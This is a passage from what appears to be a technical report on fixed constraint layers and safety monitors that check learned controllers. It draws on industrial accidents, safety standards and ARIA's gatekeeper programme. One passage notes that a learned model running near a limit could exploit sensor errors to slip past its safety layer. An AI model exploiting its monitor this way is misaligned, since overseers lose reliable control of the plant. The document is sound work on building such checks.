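Operators rarely run a dangerous plant without its constraint layer as an experiment. The alternating days in the BCOOLER trial show how to compare two controllers, and some similar comparisons are possible without removing the layer. Engineers can store every refused recommendation and replay it in a simulator to estimate how many refusals were false blocks. They can also estimate missed hazards by feeding deliberately unsafe recommendations to the layer while it is disconnected from the equipment. The first test depends on the quality of the simulator and the second on the quality of the chosen hazards, but both provide information about the layer's errors that a year without accidents doesn't.

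The number of vetoes would also help, because plants that operate very differently can all truthfully report a year without a violation. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If the constraint layer refused none of them, the learned model may be very good, but the year provides almost no evidence about the layer. If the layer refused 5,000, either the model often proposes unsafe actions or the limits are too tight. If the plant spent half the year under its backup controller, the learned model was in charge for only the other half.

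Counts of saves similarly leave out unnecessary activations, crashes the system failed to prevent, and hours flown. Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when the pilot might have pulled up a moment later.

Operators and vendors also decide which results to publish, and they have more reason to announce large energy savings than to describe a trial they stopped after repeated failovers. Published savings and safety records may therefore be better than a typical site would achieve. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported energy savings aren't always comparable and may be of little use for predicting other operators' savings.

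Ullah and colleagues propose a standard reporting format covering energy, carbon, water, the emissions from making the equipment, and whether the test ran in a simulator or a real plant. For a system with a constraint layer, the same report could include the number of recommendations, vetoes and failovers, the hours under each controller, and the findings from reviewing a sample of vetoes. BCOOLER's engineers found several of their overly tight constraints by examining individual decisions. These problems would not have shown up in an annual energy figure.

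## Accidents involving wrong readings, missing rules and unsafe fallbacks

Operators publish little about the mistakes their constraint layers make, but after a serious accident, investigators may reconstruct those mistakes to within a fraction of a second. The accidents below involved a fuel depot, two airliners and two self-driving cars. The depot and the airliners did not use learned models, but their accidents are relevant because a fixed safety function that acts on a false reading fails in the same way whether a person, ordinary software or a learned model is in control.

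### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, could hold 6 million litres of petrol. A gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room and was supposed to sound three alarms as the tank filled. If the petrol rose above those alarm levels, an independent high-level switch was supposed to sound another alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. The switch was meant to act as a constraint layer, stopping the filling regardless of the gauge reading or the operators' actions.

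The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report that the UK's safety and environment regulators published jointly in 2011, gives the sequence for the night of 10–11 December 2005:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | A delivery of unleaded petrol into tank 912 begins |
| 03:05 | The gauge reading stops rising, although the tank is still filling |
| 05:37 | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the tank's roof |
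| 06:01 | Somebody presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump, and the petrol vapour explodes almost immediately |

The accident injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

From 03:05 the Buncefield depot's records showed a constant level in the tank. All three gauge alarms depended on that one reading, so none of them sounded. Petrol was arriving at 550 m³ an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). At that rate, about 1,400 m³ entered the tank between 03:05 and 05:37, which is nearly a quarter of its capacity and far more than any practical margin for sensor error.

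The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They didn't always log the fault, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

The switch failed for a different reason. To test it, a technician lifted a lever to set off the alarm circuit, then returned the lever to horizontal. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch could no longer respond to a high level. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place, but the contractor's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. A technician could therefore confirm that the alarm circuit worked and then leave the switch unable to trigger it. Any test of a constraint layer needs to end with a check that the layer is back in service. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops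 the lever from dropping below horizontal, which is better than a warning in the manual because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

The flow in the pipeline would have been the best independent evidence that the gauge was stuck, but the supervisors couldn't see it. Another site controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors' control room had no display of whether petrol was flowing or how fast. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without their knowledge. They had put a small alarm clock in the control room and sometimes used it as a reminder that a tank was nearly full, but it was a poor check on volume because the flow rate could change.

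With the flow data, a program could have compared the volume entering the tank, minus what road tankers were drawing off, with the change in the tank's level. If the program tolerated a discrepancy of 100 m³ and no tankers were loading from tank 912, the alarm would have sounded about 11 minutes after the gauge stuck, more than two hours before the overflow.

The depot nearly had such a check. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm if the level and the filling data disagreed. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes a related function that was already installed. An operator could enter the direction in which the level should move, and the software could raise an alarm if it moved differently. The investigation's data suggest that nobody had set this up correctly for tank 912 that night.

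Even if an alarm had sounded, somebody would still have had to stop the flow. The control screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. They had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site to stop the pipeline feeding tank 912. Two hours would have been enough time for a telephone call, but many control systems have to respond sooner.

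### Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic function with one sensor

Unlike the Buncefield switch, which failed to act, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX acted when it should not have. Boeing had added it to improve the aircraft's handling when pilots flew by hand at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It was ordinary software with a fixed rule, and neither of the two accidents involved a learned model.

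On 28 October 2018, technicians in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees wrong, and the installation test didn't reveal it. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew stopped it by switching off the stabiliser's automatic trim and landed safely. Afterwards they reported some of the faults, but not the stall warning that had run throughout the flight or the fact that they had switched off the trim.

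Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, with the same faulty sensor. MCAS activated repeatedly, and this crew didn't identify the moving stabiliser as the problem. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX with a false angle-of-attack reading crashed in Ethiopia.

AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesia's accident investigators concluded MCAS was vulnerable because it relied on a single sensor. The rule did what its designers intended, but it acted on a false estimate of the aircraft's state. If the angle of attack had been as high as the sensor indicated, pushing the nose down might have been the right response.

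The readings from the left and right angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees from the take-off run until the end of the recording. A simple comparison could have kept MCAS off whenever they differed by more than a few degrees. With only two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is right, so its response must be safe in either case. Leaving MCAS off would probably have been safe here, since the previous crew had flown on to Jakarta without it. A function that must keep working after a sensor fails needs a third source of evidence.

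The pilots were supposed to be the last safeguard. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Their manuals and training hadn't mentioned MCAS, and the aircraft had no working alert for a disagreement between the two sensors. The instruments instead gave several warnings about the effects of the disagreement. Shortly after take-off, for example, the captain's display showed an altitude of 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. An operator who has to override a constraint layer needs to see which reading the layer is using, and secondary alarms can hide that.

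False sensor readings matter most for layers that replace or adjust an action. A command from such a layer, unlike a simple veto, can steer a working machine into an accident, so designers have to consider how the layer will respond to the worst reading its sensors can produce. For MCAS, a cap on the stabiliser's total movement would have limited the effect of a false reading, but also the help available when the reading was true.

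### Tempe: a rule that delayed braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the software made of her after that:

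| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
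| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate her speed and direction. It then treated her as stationary or assigned her a typical goal for the new class. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal would normally be to travel along the lane. The designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

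The SUV's existing sensors were enough to expose this error. Two positions measured a second apart give an object's speed and direction, whatever the object is. A fixed check that tracked every object this way, ignoring the labels, could have predicted that the pedestrian was walking into the SUV's lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its classification changed.

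The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a fixed rule then kept it from braking immediately. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently for no reason. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that happened while its test vehicles were driving themselves, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind, so sudden braking did carry a risk.

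The rule acted as a constraint layer that blocked emergency braking, with the human operator as the fallback. But the system did not alert her when it began suppressing the braking. She had been looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The system alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she began to steer too late to make any difference.

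After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as the two limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software would only sound the alert and slow down gradually, so the vehicle braked less when a collision was certain than when it was avoidable.

The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began, travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s). If it had braked at 7 m/s² straight away, its speed at the impact would have been roughly

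```
√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph
```

instead of the actual 39 mph. This ignores the time that brakes take to reach full force. With Uber's limit on how quickly deceleration could change, the impact speed would still have been 30 to 35 mph. That limit makes for smoother braking, but in an emergency it took away most of the benefit of braking at all.

Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency brake whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and that the brake unit had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. These were real engineering problems, but switching off the factory system removed the only automatic brake that didn't depend on Uber's classification of the pedestrian.

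Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a dark road. The SUV was travelling at just over 43 mph when the brake would have activated, at the top of the speed range for which Volvo designed its pedestrian detection. The 17 out of 20 is therefore best read as an upper estimate, though even a partial reduction in speed could have mattered.

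The test fleet had already travelled this route about 50,000 times, but Uber hadn't corrected the rule that suppressed braking or the loss of tracking data, perhaps because these flaws became fatal only when somebody crossed at the wrong place while the operator was looking away. After the crash, Uber let its system brake as hard as permitted even when this could only reduce the severity of an impact, and made the Volvo safeguards available while its own system was driving.

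### San Francisco: pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

The fallback in Tempe came too late, but in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi's fallback further injured a pedestrian whom the car had already hit. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from engineering consultants.

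A human driver in the next lane struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The software had classified the collision as a side impact. Its rule for side impacts was to leave the traffic lane, which is sensible when two cars have scraped each other but not when a person is under the car. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software also failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was less reason to move than it calculated.

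Engineers call the state that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level possible. The name can make a fallback sound as if it is always safe, but someone still has to check that it suits the situation.

Several pieces of evidence contradicted the side-impact classification. The car had tracked the pedestrian on and off until 0.3 seconds before it hit her, and its front bumper had touched her first. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The car would have stayed still if a rule had required it to account for every recently tracked pedestrian before moving off.

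The car stopped because its software detected wheel slip, not because it recognised a person. Two seconds after the car started to pull over, its left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph while the car moved much more slowly, because the woman's body was holding it back. At 5.8 seconds after the impact, the software responded to the slip by entering a degraded mode that brought the car gradually to a halt. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The comparison between wheel speed and actual movement limited the harm, although nobody had designed it for this accident. But it could act only after the dragging had begun, and the car needed another three seconds to stop.

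The software also treated uncertainty differently before and after the collision. Just before the impact, it could no longer reliably classify the pedestrian but still detected something in the lane. It treated this as a possible vulnerable road user and braked hard, though too late. Once the car had stopped, the same uncertainty no longer kept it from moving. A consistent policy would have kept the car stopped until a person had looked. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over.

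Waiting can also be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing. Cruise had faced public criticism over stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. But the case for waiting is much stronger when a car has just hit something it can't identify than when it has merely lost its route.

A missing rule may have contributed before anyone was hurt. When the pedestrian first walked across the robotaxi's lane, in a crosswalk and against the signal, the car was accelerating. It went from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds that she was in its lane, because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct as far as it went. California law nevertheless requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and a fixed layer could enforce something close to that:

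```
if a pedestrian is in the crosswalk ahead and in this lane,
then veto any increase in speed
```

The rule needs only the pedestrian's position, which the car had. With it, the car would have been moving more slowly and further back when the other driver struck her. That might have kept the car from hitting her, since the consultants calculated that it could have avoided all contact by braking when she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

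In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The recall document, published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the defect as the car pulling over instead of remaining stationary. NHTSA (2025) closed its investigation on 14 January 2025, quoting Cruise's statement that the new version would have kept the car where it was. By then Cruise had ceased operating and none of its software was still in use on public roads, so there is no continuing record by which to judge the corrected fallback.

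### Why accident reports can't give a failure rate

Investigators study these cases because something went badly wrong, so protections that worked are mostly missing from the record, as with the chemical deliveries. The Buncefield gauge had stuck repeatedly without causing an explosion, but the public learned this only because a later episode caused one.

Collecting more accident reports wouldn't show how often vetoes prevent collisions. Manufacturers testing autonomous vehicles in California must report any collision that causes damage, injury or death. By 9 January 2026, the state's vehicle regulator, the California DMV, had received 915 reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles. That total excludes collisions that a veto prevented, and it doesn't separate those the autonomous car caused from those in which somebody ran into it.

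The Cruise investigation came closer to giving a rate, because NHTSA also looked at incidents without a collision. It analysed 2,759 reports, of which Cruise had identified 1,113 as involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts, about 0.4%, ended in a collision with the pedestrian, and three of the five caused an injury. The figures don't show how likely the car was to hit any pedestrian it met, because Cruise chose which incidents counted as conflicts and uneventful encounters weren't included. They also don't separate incidents in which a fixed check intervened from those in which the planner avoided the pedestrian by itself.

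Claims that a correction would have prevented an accident need similar caution, since they often come from the company that made the product. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's statement that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian in Tempe and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That may well be true, but the engineers knew about this crossing when they revised the software, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a crossing they hadn't seen.

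The quality of the evidence varies by case. In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's data with recordings from the Volvo's own control units and found that the two records of the vehicle's movements matched. For San Francisco, much of the public evidence comes from work that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, excludes the cars' safety from its scope, and the consultants' technical report is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents present the company as favourably as possible. The details of the dragging are credible partly because they don't help Cruise. The redacted parts might reveal further missed chances to stop.

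Hindsight also makes the missing checks look easier than they are. After Buncefield, it is clear that the flow should have been compared with the level, but the accident does not show how often that comparison would have stopped a normal delivery because a tanker was loading or a meter was slightly out. The people running the tank could have worked this out from the depot's records of ordinary nights if they had had access to the flow readings.

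## What standards bodies and regulators accept

Process engineers had formal rules for safety functions long before they used learned models. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both apply to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a constraint layer with correct logic can still fail to qualify because of its sensor or valve.

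### Independent protection layers

A protection layer is a device or procedure, such as a high-level trip or a relief valve, that can stop a dangerous event from becoming an accident. It counts as independent if it works whatever caused the event and even if other layers have failed. An automatic trip therefore normally needs its own sensor, logic and valve. The three gauge alarms at Buncefield would count as one layer at most, because they all depended on the same reading.

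Engineers also estimate each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 covers average PFDs from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. The PFD depends on how often somebody tests the layer. If a float switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average. The PFD is therefore about 0.02 faults per year × 0.5 years = 0.01. With a test every five years, it would be about 0.05.

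A trip works only if all its parts work, so their PFDs roughly add up. With invented but plausible values:

```
sensor 0.010 + logic 0.001 + valve 0.009 = 0.020
```

Perfect logic would improve this total only to 0.019. IEC 61511 also limits engineers to claiming at most a tenfold risk reduction for protection that runs inside the ordinary control system. This limit applies to a constraint layer written as extra code in that system, however good its rules are.

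Probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits safety functions that have to act no more than about once a year, but a layer that checks a learned model may have to act much more often. If a hypothetical scheduler at a water works made 20 unsafe recommendations a year, a layer that failed once in 100 demands would let one through every five years on average. For functions that act this often, IEC 61508 instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

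### Two failures with one cause

If two layers each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Suppose instead that 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply:

```
independent:  0.01 × 0.01                    = 0.00010
5% shared:    (0.95 × 0.01)² + 0.05 × 0.01   = 0.00059
```

That is about 5.9 in 10,000, nearly six times the original figure. The shared cause accounts for about 85% of the total, so making the rest of either layer more reliable would barely reduce it. Even a 1% share would double the original figure.

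A constraint layer that reads the same sensors as the learned model can do much worse than this. Suppose a scheduler would overfill the storage tank once every ten years, and the layer fails once in 100 demands for reasons of its own. With separate sensors, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both read the same gauge, and 20% of the attempts to overfill happen because that gauge reads far too low. The layer lets all of those through:

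```
0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.208
```

The layer now fails about one demand in five, and the tank overflows about once in 48 years. This falls short of SIL 1, and perfect logic would only reduce the probability of failure per demand to 0.200. To reach the SIL 1 threshold of 1 in 10, engineers would have to show that the shared gauge causes no more than about 9% of the attempts. A model that learns to run close to a limit, as BCOOLER did, could raise that share by exploiting errors in the gauge.

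The shared input at tank 7 is the register of contents, so giving the layer its own pH probe would add more independence than adding a second reasoner.

### Functional safety standards and learned models

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety and AI. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some forbid it. The report describes methods but imposes no requirements. Its subjects include conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, which is the role of a constraint layer.

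TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their effect on safety. At levels A and B, the AI is part of the safety system or helps engineers develop it. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, segregation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function.

A learned scheduler behind a constraint layer probably belongs at level C, since every unsafe recommendation is another demand on the layer. To claim level D, engineers would need to show that the layer can handle any number and pattern of unsafe recommendations. Only level D allows the model to keep learning during operation, and existing safety methods apply at that level even if nobody knows how to verify the model.

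The design advice is consistent with the storage tank calculations. Simple limits on a model's output can be so restrictive that the system just reproduces the limiter's behavior, which defeats the purpose of using a learned model. Such limits are also usually unsuitable for systems that respond slowly to commands. For those systems, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes barrier functions and invariant sets, with a switch to a conventional controller while a safe state is still reachable. It also recommends combining redundancy with diversity, including different sensors.

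A successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence*, is in preparation. Part 1 is to contain requirements, and ISO/IEC registered the project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance, and the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, lists conventional safety functions around AI systems within its scope. Part 3 gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed voting or comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. A manufacturer can use the drafts to prepare, but can't yet use them to claim compliance with a finished specification.

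An ontology reasoner could in principle serve as the fixed layer under IEC 61508, which covers software whatever logic it implements. Its supplier would need to document how it was developed and tested, and guarantee that it answers before the deadline. General-purpose reasoners can't guarantee that for every input. A lookup table that the reasoner fills in advance would be easier to qualify. The reasoner would then be an engineering tool, and only the table and the simple program that reads it would perform the safety function. People could check all 60 entries in the table for the water works.

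### Run-time assurance for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which ASTM lists as active, is the closest match to the Simplex architecture. Written mainly for drones, it describes an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function around an uncertified component, which can be a learned autopilot or commercial software that ASTM describes as not developed to traditional aerospace standards.

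If an aircraft uses an uncertified component, the components that protect against its failures must reach the level of assurance set by the aircraft's safety assessment. The manufacturer can then update the uncertified component with fewer changes to the approval, so a fixed layer has commercial value beyond preventing accidents. The appendices include examples on a ground-collision avoidance system, a machine-learning autopilot, and timing and latency.

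An ontology reasoner used as the safety monitor would have to meet the assurance level and the timing requirements. The Thales assistant's reasoner wouldn't have qualified as it stood, since some of its runs exceeded their one-second limit. A precomputed table might qualify if the aircraft's possible situations are few enough to list.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who included authors from the US aviation regulator, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explained the thinking behind the revision of F3269. Their involvement makes F3269 a well-informed expert view of good design, but it doesn't show whether the practice reduces accidents. ASTM presents the practice as a likely way for complex functions to gain acceptance when traditional methods have made them hard to certify.

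### European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, a law adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, software can be a safety component. If a safety component has fully or partly self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part in assessing it.

Fixed constraint layers and reasoners with fixed axioms fall outside that category because they don't learn. The manufacturer still has to show that the layer meets the regulation's other safety requirements. If a machine's control system does evolve, the regulation forbids the machine from acting beyond its defined task and movement space. A constraint layer is an obvious way to enforce this limit, but the regulation doesn't require one.

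Meeting a technical standard doesn't automatically satisfy the law. In *Semi-Automated Verification of Functional Safety Configurations*, Acker (2025) explains that under the Machinery Directive, complying with IEC 62061, a standard for machinery, creates a presumption of legal conformity, but complying with the related standard IEC 61508 does not. He also asks how a judge would interpret a data file with the force of law if such standards were turned into ontologies.

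### Checking a factory with OWL

Acker's thesis at TU Wien tested whether software could check safety requirements automatically. His imaginary factory has two rooms of robots separated by a removable wall. One of the eight requirements is that each active emergency-stop button must cover every machine visible from it. He checked four configurations:

- the normal layout;
- a machine disconnected from the safety network;
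- the wall removed, so that each button was in view of every machine;
- a new machine added without any other configuration.

The software gave the expected result each time and described the violations in plain language.

The OWL reasoner derived facts and used disjointness axioms to catch mistakes in the data, such as a machine entered where a stop button belonged. But many requirements depended on the absence of something, such as a connection or a wall, which OWL can't infer under the open-world assumption. Acker therefore used SHACL to validate the data. He wrote each safety requirement in SPARQL, a query language for graph data, as a search for violations.

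Somebody also had to enter by hand which areas were visible from each other. The software could reject a line of sight that a recorded wall blocked, but it couldn't detect a line of sight that nobody had entered. If workers removed a wall and forgot to update the visibility data, the factory could pass the check even though its stop buttons no longer covered every visible machine.

Acker rated the modelling process "good" and the verification process "very good". He had designed the factory, simplified the requirements and chosen the tests himself, and he left open whether the method works for larger factories. The experiment supports using ontologies to help engineers review a configuration before production starts. It didn't test a reasoner that vetoes commands while machines are running, and Acker says people must take final responsibility for safety.

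### Advice for critical infrastructure

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners in the US and six other countries. The document gives advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Its strongest statement on safety is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can hallucinate.

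This advice rules out letting a language model make the final decision on whether a valve may open, but it still allows a learned model to recommend a setting that a fixed layer then checks. Applying the advice to an ontology reasoner would be a stretch. The document counts even ladder logic, a conventional way of programming industrial controllers, as AI without machine learning, and it counts some safety instrumented systems the same way.

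In their section on failsafe mechanisms, CISA and its partners advise operators to make AI systems fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations. They also advise operators to add the new ways the system can fail, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to their safety and incident procedures. The section sets no failure probability or test interval, and it doesn't require separate sensors.

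In other sections, the agencies advise operators to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. They recommend limiting active control by AI without human involvement, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors as points at which a person can step in. They also want staff trained to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses.

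The agencies expect that software safety thresholds can shift from set limits to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Anomaly detection could expose subtle faults that a fixed limit misses. But replacing the limit with a learned detector could weaken the fixed layer, because an unusual plant state could cause errors in both the detector and the controller. Adding the detector while keeping the limit would avoid this.

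### Requirements, opinion and evidence

The documents differ in legal force, and most leave the choice of logic to the designer.

| Document | Force | What it asks for | Ontology reasoner at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Voluntary standards, often used in contracts and by regulators | Independence and a stated failure rate | Possible in principle, but hard to qualify |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative report | Describes segregation, supervision and diversity | Possible in principle |
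| ASTM F3269-21 | Voluntary standard | Assured monitor, switch and recovery function | Only with sufficient assurance and a guaranteed response time |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law | Self-evolving machines stay within their defined task and space | Possible, if the machine meets the other requirements |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary advice | Return to non-AI control and plans for AI failure | Not specifically addressed |

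A legal requirement isn't evidence that the required measure works. Protection-layer calculations strongly support requiring separate sensors, but the results depend on the failure rates and shared causes of failure that engineers enter. CISA and its partners support their advice with reasoning and a fictional predictive-maintenance example, but they don't compare accident rates at sites that followed the advice with rates at sites that didn't.

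Comparing accident rates with and without a requirement would be difficult because serious accidents are rare. If a requirement halved the rate from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 site-years, researchers would need more than 40,000 site-years with the requirement, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to rule out other differences between the sites as the cause.

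Measurable requirements let a regulator find a weak layer before an accident. For example, if a site claims that its level trip fails once in 100 demands, ten failures in 100 realistic tests would be strong evidence against the claim. An instruction to "fail gracefully" can't be tested until someone defines what it means for the plant. But even when a requirement is measurable, passing the tests doesn't show how many injuries the layer prevents.

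### The UK's plan for gatekeepers

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a programme that aimed to go further than current standards. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its researchers were to develop mathematical models of real systems, safety specifications, and proofs that a computer could check. A "gatekeeper" would use these to keep powerful AI within verified limits in areas such as energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

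ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then programme director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the skills the programme had planned to develop in specialised systems. ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for that machine-learning work and expanded the scope of its verification tools beyond the control of physical systems.

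In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. She presents no evidence for this judgement about politics and timing. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She considers this urgent because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems. Dalrymple's additional reason was that information technology gives faster feedback, so the programme could have an effect sooner.

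Another precedent comes from HACMS, a cybersecurity programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. Ammann notes that the effort of writing proofs has historically grown too fast for large systems, and hopes that AI can reduce it. HACMS is good evidence that verification can make software harder to break into, but not that a gatekeeper can recognise every unsafe action in a chemical plant.

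One proposed project is a verified firewall for connections to power grids, water systems and air traffic control. It could help stop an intruder from sending false commands to a plant's tanks. But if the plant's own scheduler recommended the wrong tank, the firewall would let the command through because it would come from an authorised source.

Physical systems remain a later goal of the programme. Ammann's list of possible applications includes water and wastewater operations, industrial process control, robots around people, and energy networks. One design resembles the Simplex architecture and includes a certificate for the behaviour of the whole system. As of May 2026, ARIA still had money to allocate to applications, and the programme was due to finish at the end of 2027.

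Even with faster proofs, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people would have to examine these carefully. The programme therefore also funds work on tools that help people find missing cases, and on monitors that compare observations with the mathematical model during operation.
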